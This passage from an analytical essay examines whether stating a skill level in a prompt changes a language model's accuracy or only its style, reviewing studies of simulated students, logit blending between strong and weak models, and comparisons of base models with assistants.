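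Asking a model for more competence may not move it along a single scale. At some point the most probable author changes from an outstanding human to a machine, and style, subject matter and typical mistakes may all change together. The register-mixture account predicts such a jump. A defender of the graded-competence account could reply that researchers should set the variable directly by steering, so that the model does not have to infer what kind of author would produce an unlikely text. But steering also has a limit, since Karvonen's chess model began to make illegal moves when he added too much of the skill vector.

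AI authors also make it harder to tell whether a model has exceeded the best authors in its training data. If that data includes work by strong AI systems, a model that outperforms every human author may still be imitating one of those systems.

### A result that would favour a graded variable

The high scores of 2026 systems do not show whether a predictor can exceed its best authors, because companies also train these systems by reinforcement learning. That training rewards success, so the limit on what imitation can achieve does not apply to them. AlphaZero used reinforcement learning to become far stronger at chess than any human, without imitating human games.

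A useful test therefore needs a model trained only to predict text written by authors of known skill. Researchers could adapt the arithmetic experiment with synthetic authors so that no author answers more than 80% of problems correctly. They would prompt the network with 200 right answers and measure the probability it gives to the right answer to the next problem.

A network with a stored list of authors would give about 80%, because its best author would be the best available explanation for the right answers so far. A network that estimated the success rate from the share of right answers so far, using the add-one rule that Cagnetta and Christensen describe, would give 201/202, or 99.5%. A vote that cancels out scattered errors could not produce the higher figure, because the researchers would read the probability at a temperature of 1. Selecting the best author for each problem could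 not produce it either, because no author is better than 80% at any of them. Each problem is a single sum, so there are also no separate facts to combine.

A result well above 80% would show that the network had a continuous estimate that extends beyond its data, but that estimate might only reflect the number of right answers in arithmetic, not general competence. To test this, the researchers could add spelling as a second subject, again with no author above 80%, and give the network a spelling task after 200 right answers in arithmetic. If it then gave correct spellings a probability well above 80%, evidence from arithmetic would have raised its spelling performance beyond that of any author. A graded variable shared across subjects could explain this result, but a list of registers with fixed quality could not.

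A network that stopped at 80% might still have such a variable, since the Decision Transformer experiments show that a network can follow a scale closely within its data but not beyond it.

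## Whether stating a skill level changes a language model's competence or only its style

The simplest way to set a language model's competence would be to name a level in the prompt. Users already try this, for example by telling a model to "act as if you were a world-class programmer" (*Playing Dumb*), and test designers ask models to answer as weak or average students would. If the share of correct answers rises and falls with the stated level, then stating a level controls competence. If only the wording changes, the model may represent style and competence separately, or its later training as an assistant may have fixed its competence at a high level.

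The register-mixture account predicts that wording and accuracy will change together, while the graded-competence account allows the wording to change alone.

### Expert and novice prompts

Naming an expert once made a large difference, as the "Professor Smith" prompt did on TruthfulQA, but later assistants have shown much smaller effects.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models four sets of 667 to 1,385 exam questions each. The models answered first with no stated level, then as a weak, a medium and a strong student. The team kept the descriptions of these students brief to find out how the models themselves interpreted the levels. The table shows the average accuracy of the 21 models.

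| Exam | No level | Weak student | Medium student | Strong student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 89.4% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.4% |
| English reading | 76.3% | 75.7% | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 78.8% | 78.8% | 79.0% | 78.8% |
| SAT mathematics | 82.6% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 82.7% |

Li and colleagues describe the changes as typically below 1% and generally in the expected direction, but their detailed results show little sign of a direction. The strong-student prompt beat the weak-student prompt in 45 of the 84 combinations of model and exam, about what chance would give. A few models changed more. Llama 2 13B lost 5.5 percentage points on the medical questions as a weak student. GPT-3.5 gained 3.5 points in SAT mathematics as a strong student but also 2.3 as a weak one, so the stated level explains little of the improvement.

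An older experiment gave a similar result for the top of the scale. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 Benedetto and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to answer questions as students at five skill levels. It answered 90% correctly at the highest level and 92% with no level stated.

The failure of expert prompts is weak evidence for either account. Developers train assistants to answer correctly, so an assistant probably uses most of its knowledge by default, and a request for expertise can add little. Similarly, adding the skill vector to Karvonen's chess model helped only slightly in ordinary games. Some of the models that Li and colleagues tested had plenty of room to improve. Llama 2 7B answered 39.7% of the English reading questions correctly with no stated level and 40.9% as a strong student. But it may have lacked the ability to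 do better, whatever level the prompt stated.

Novice prompts are more informative than expert prompts, because a model that can answer a question correctly can also answer it incorrectly. If telling the model to answer as a weak student leaves its accuracy unchanged, the reason cannot be a lack of ability. Either the stated level did not affect whatever controls the model's competence, or something else overrode that effect.

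### Simulated schoolchildren

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with real children, using 71,789 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 gave to 750 questions about short texts. They prompted six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader, aged 10 or 11, who "may not always answer correctly".

The pupils were right 68.7% of the time and the models between 95.6% and 98.5%. The more capable model in a family was further from the pupils, with Gemini 3.7 Flash scoring 98.5% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 97.2%. The models' scores also varied far less than the pupils'. Random guessing was right only 37.8% of the time, but its distribution of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was, by the researchers' measure.

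A good predictor of a fifth-grader's answers would have made many more mistakes than these models did. The models' sampling temperature of 0.7 explains only a small part of the gap. On a true-or-false question that 69% of pupils get right, a perfect predictor sampling at 0.7 would be right about 76% of the time. The assistants were evidently not predicting such a pupil's answers, even though the prompt described the pupil and the task.

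An and colleagues found the same with older students. They gave three models from different companies 379 algebra questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, and five descriptions of students with different levels of mastery. The models scored between 96.8% and 100% with every description, including one of a "struggling student who has low mastery of most algebra concepts".

Stating a skill level sometimes changes a model's accuracy. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) used 489 questions from the American national tests for grades 4, 8 and 12 to place 11 models on the same ability scale as real pupils. Prompts that named a grade changed the models' performance. But according to a review of this work in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), some models did not become more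 able as the stated grade rose. For those models, the stated grade was not much like a scale of competence. Education Week (2025) also reports that no model matched real pupils in any of the three grades.

### Suppressing one skill at a time

Assistants can give wrong answers when a prompt asks for them explicitly. In *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) described students by the mathematical skills they had and lacked. A fourth-grader, for example, might be good at measurement and algebra but not understand fractions or place value. The team tested every combination of four skills in grade 4 (16 students) and three skills in grade 5 (8 students). Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o each played every student, answering 100 multiple-choice questions for that student's grade.

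The prompts took three forms. One told the model to answer correctly where the student had the skill and to make consistent mistakes where the student lacked it. Another gave examples of right and wrong answers without these instructions, and the third combined the two. The team scored each simulated student by the typical gap between the requested accuracy for each skill, which was 1 or 0, and the accuracy the model achieved:

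error = √((1/K) × Σₖ (requestedₖ − achievedₖ)²)

*K* is the number of skills. A model that ignored the description and answered everything correctly would have an average error of about 0.67 over the 16 students in grade 4. With instructions or examples alone, errors ranged from 0.46 to 0.59 across the two grades, so the models followed the descriptions only partly. The combined prompt lowered the error to 0.08 in grade 4 and 0.12 in grade 5.

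This worked better with some models than others. Claude's accuracy on the missing skills fell to 7.6% of its normal level in grade 4 and 16.2% in grade 5, while its accuracy on other skills stayed close to normal. DeepSeek correctly answered many more of the questions it was supposed to get wrong than Claude did. GPT-4o suppressed some skills well but correctly answered 38% of grade 4 fraction questions when simulating a student with no grasp of fractions.

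Suppressing one skill had little effect on the others. Across simulated students, accuracies in different skills correlated at about −0.10 in grade 4 and between −0.10 and −0.24 in grade 5. If one competence variable had controlled all the skills, these correlations should have been strongly positive.

This is still poor evidence against a shared variable, because the prompts listed both the skills the student had and those the student lacked. A model that followed the list would show independent skills regardless of how it represented competence. A better test would use a prompt that states only that a student cannot do fractions, then check whether the model also makes more mistakes in geometry. If it did, the model would be inferring a general weakness that the prompt had not requested.

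The low scores also suggest that the models could still identify the right answers. Each question had four options, so guessing would give about 25% accuracy, but Claude's accuracy on grade 4 fractions fell to zero when the profile excluded them. The more likely explanation is that the model found the right answers and avoided them, because the prompt instructed it to make mistakes. A real student with a firm misconception could also score below 25%, since the wrong options included plausible errors. Maia-2 also retained its knowledge of the board when set to play at a low rating, although nothing suggests that it found the best move and avoided it.

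Asking a model to predict a student's answers may have a different effect from asking it to act as the student. An and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Xinyi Lu and Xu Wang gave a model a list of topics that a student had mastered or found confusing, and asked it to predict the student's answers. Accuracy was 85.2% on mastered topics and 11.0% on confusing ones. However, the study used only 20 questions, and the list specified what the student would get wrong, as did the prompts of Apartsin and colleagues.

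### Building the levels in between

Most real students fall between complete mastery and none, and prompts have the most trouble producing these intermediate levels. In *PS²*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) produced them by blending an ordinary Llama assistant, which played the best student, with a smaller Llama model, which they had trained on wrong solutions to play the worst.

Before a language model assigns probabilities to the next word or word fragment, it computes a score for each option, called a logit. The method blends the two models' logits at every step:

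z(p) = (1 − p) × z_weak + p × z_strong

The number *p* sets the level, from 0 for the weak model to 1 for the strong one. Suppose a question has two options, and the strong model gives the right one a probability of 90% while the weak model gives it 30%. With *p* at one half, the blend gives it 66%, close to the 60% from averaging the two probabilities. The results differ because averaging logits means averaging the log odds rather than the probabilities.

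Liu and colleagues tested three, five and seven levels on mathematics questions from Eedi, an online learning platform. Accuracy rose with the level in every case. Prompts that named the levels, or varied how much relevant knowledge they gave the student, sometimes reversed the order when the levels were close together. With the knowledge prompts, the supposedly weakest students were the most accurate, probably because long lists of facts made the questions harder to follow.

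Two fixed models and a dial produce a smooth range of accuracy, much as two registers do when a prompt changes their weights. The researchers supplied the dial from outside, so its success does not show that either model contains a graded variable. Prompts at five and seven levels failed, which shows that stated levels did not work as a fine control in these assistants of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The models may still have had a graded variable that another kind of prompt could set.

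Other methods also obtain graded accuracy by taking the decision away from the prompted model:

- An and colleagues split algebra into 864 small facts and gave each simulated student a probability of mastering each one. In the simplest version of their method, a program makes a random draw for every fact that a question needs, and the student fails if any draw fails. A question that needs three facts is then right 73% of the time for a student with a 90% chance of applying each, and 22% of the time for a student with a 60% chance. The language model only writes an explanation to fit the result. Accuracy under their full method ranged from 44.1% for the weakest students to 85.2% for the strongest.
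- Balog and Bakken made a model take a limited number of notes on a text and then answer from the notes alone. This brought its scores closer to those of real pupils, because the model no longer had all the information it needed.
- *One LLM Does Not Simulate All Students* (2026) paired each student with whichever model had the most similar pattern of abilities. This was more faithful at all levels than using one model for everyone.

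Further training can also teach a model to respond to a stated level. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model to reproduce how often students of different labelled abilities choose each option. Its predictions were good enough to estimate the difficulty of questions it had not seen. A language model can therefore learn a graded relation between a stated ability and the chance of a right answer. But this model was trained with ability labels, as Maia-2 was trained with ratings, so the result does not show that a model would learn the same relation from ordinary text. In an earlier experiment of this kind, *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt also contained the correct answer, so the model only had to predict whether a student at the stated level would give it.

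### Correct work with bad spelling, and polished work with mistakes

Most of these experiments record only which option the model chose, so they show that accuracy stayed high but not whether style changed. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on both. They scored how closely the text of simulated short answers in science resembled real students' answers, where 1 means the two sets of text are indistinguishable. On new questions, naming a level raised the score from 0.06 to 0.56 for the smaller model and from 0.19 to 0.67 for the larger one. Naming a level did not reliably control the same models' accuracy on the mathematics questions.

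This looks like a change in style without a corresponding change in competence, but the comparison has weaknesses. The score depends on the content of the answers as well as their wording, so it could rise because the model made more of the students' mistakes. The accuracy results also come from a different subject. On science questions from new topic areas, naming a level improved the match for the larger model and worsened it for the smaller one.

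The team's training of its weak model separates style from correctness more cleanly. They had GPT-4o write solutions with conceptual and procedural errors, and showed it the small model's own answers so that it would match their format and style. After training on these solutions, the small model made more mistakes but still wrote fluently. When the team instead lowered accuracy by adding random noise to the strong model, the text became less like that of real students. A model can therefore learn to be less competent while its style stays much the same. This took further training, so it doesn't show how a prompt affects an existing model.

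Yuan et al. (2026) argue in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* that a simulated student must have the right knowledge before it matters whether the student sounds right. The same distinction helps test the two accounts. The test that varies spelling and correctness separately is the most informative, because when a prompt changes both, we can't tell which one affected the model. The Codex experiment came close, because its buggy examples looked ordinary, but the researchers measured only whether the new code worked.

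The table uses the tutors and beginners from the earlier example. Tutors are right 90% of the time and misspell a word in 5% of their sentences, while beginners are right 30% of the time and misspell a word in 50% of theirs. The prompt contains three one-sentence answers. For comparison, the table includes a graded model in which authors' success rates are spread evenly from 30% to 90% and their misspelling rates from 5% to 50%, and the two rates are unrelated.

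| Three answers in the prompt | Next answer right, two registers | Next answer misspelled, two registers | Next answer right, graded | Next answer misspelled, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well spelled | 90% | 5% | 73% | 21% |
| Right, misspelled | 32% | 49% | 73% | 40% |
| Wrong, well spelled | 31% | 49% | 44% | 21% |
| Wrong, misspelled | 30% | 50% | 44% | 40% |

The accounts differ most when the signals conflict. After three wrong but well-spelled answers, the two-register model assigns a high probability to the author being a beginner, so it predicts bad spelling even though the answers contained none. The graded model predicts more mistakes but no change in spelling. After three right but misspelled answers, the two-register model predicts mostly wrong answers, while the spelling doesn't affect the graded model's accuracy.

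Under the graded-competence account, spelling can be evidence about competence, so a realistic graded model would show some influence in both directions, and the size of that influence is what matters. If strong evidence about correctness can outweigh the spelling, the two quantities are separate in the model, even if they are correlated. Long prompts can test this, because in a graded model 50 correct answers should leave little uncertainty about the author's competence, however bad the spelling.

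An experiment on author competence should show the model finished work instead of describing its author. An assistant can treat "answer as a weak student" as an instruction about tone, and developers already give models direct instructions about surface features. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), for example, told simulated users that they could make typing errors and leave out punctuation. Such an instruction can change the spelling without giving any evidence about competence. Examples of an author's work provide that evidence, and assistants still respond to it in some settings. Coding agents wrote less secure programs when they worked next to insecure code, although much of that effect appears to be imitation of local patterns.

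### Whether later training fixed the competence

Li and colleagues argue that capable models cannot stop using what they know, because their objective of answering correctly overrides the stated skill level. If so, the flat accuracy across stated levels comes from post-training and shows little about how a model trained only to predict text represents authors. The natural test is to give the same prompts to a base model and to the assistant made from it.

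*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) ran this comparison for opinions. The team used three pairs of models, made from Qwen3-14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, and 59 questions about the economy from an American survey. Each model answered many times as a member of the public, either with no description or as one of six kinds of person, such as a Republican or someone with a high income. Another model sorted the free-text answers into the survey's four options. The team then measured how far the simulated answers were from the real ones along the scale of options.

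| Model pair | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.457 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 |

Giving every option an equal share would have produced a distance of 0.582. The two larger assistants did worse than that, and the smallest did barely better. The base models were closer to the public under all seven conditions. When the team asked the models to state the percentages directly, the assistants were generally more accurate. They contained some information about how people answer, but their in-character answers did not reflect it.

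The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The base models continued an interview between two people, while the assistants were told to play a participant. The assistants also answered at a temperature of 1.5, chosen to make their answers more varied, but they still repeated the same word pairs 8 to 14 times as heavily as the base models did.

Two smaller findings support the same conclusion. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that human text is about as predictable to base models as their own output, while assistants predict their own output much better than human text. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Qwen3.5-4B-Base imitated real users on a writing task better than the assistant version did. The paper describes this result as preliminary because it covers one pair of models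 and one task.

Later training therefore seems to make a model worse at imitating people. Grief-Albert and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, that the model plays an assistant who is playing the person instead of predicting the person directly. They also allow for the simpler explanation that later training just makes a model's output less varied.

Their results also show that assistants respond to the people that prompts describe. The assistants exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%. In the student experiments, by contrast, assistants nearly erased the difference between weak and strong students. A general loss of sensitivity to personas cannot easily explain both results, but training that rewards correct answers can, because economic opinions have no correct answers to reward. This only compares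 different experiments on different models, but it is some evidence that later training kept the assistants' competence in particular from changing with the persona.

A comparison of this kind is missing for competence. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured opinions, not correctness, and the student experiments by Li, Balog, An, Apartsin and their colleagues tested assistants. So none of these results shows whether a base model gives more wrong answers when its prompt mentions a weak student. They also don't show what happens in the largest commercial systems, whose developers do not release the base versions.

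A base model could be given a document that would naturally state a skill level, such as a marked exam paper with the student's score at the top, and left to fill in the answers. If its accuracy followed the score and the assistants' accuracy did not, later training would be responsible for the difference. If the base model changed only its wording, that would be much better evidence that prediction training itself separates style from competence. It would also weaken the case that stated evidence of skill affects competence at all.

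For now, the assistants' results are hard to reconcile with the strict register-mixture account, under which a model should not write like a struggling student and answer like an expert. A defender can point out that some training text has this combination. Textbook authors and teachers write model answers in a child's voice, and those answers are almost always right. A request to "answer as a fifth-grader" may select that register instead of the real homework of ten-year-olds. On the graded-competence account, the request changed the style while later training held the competence fixed. A prompt containing a real pupil's mistakes could test the defender's reply, because it would fit the teachers' register poorly. If the defender is right, the model's accuracy should fall much further with that prompt than with one that only names the grade.
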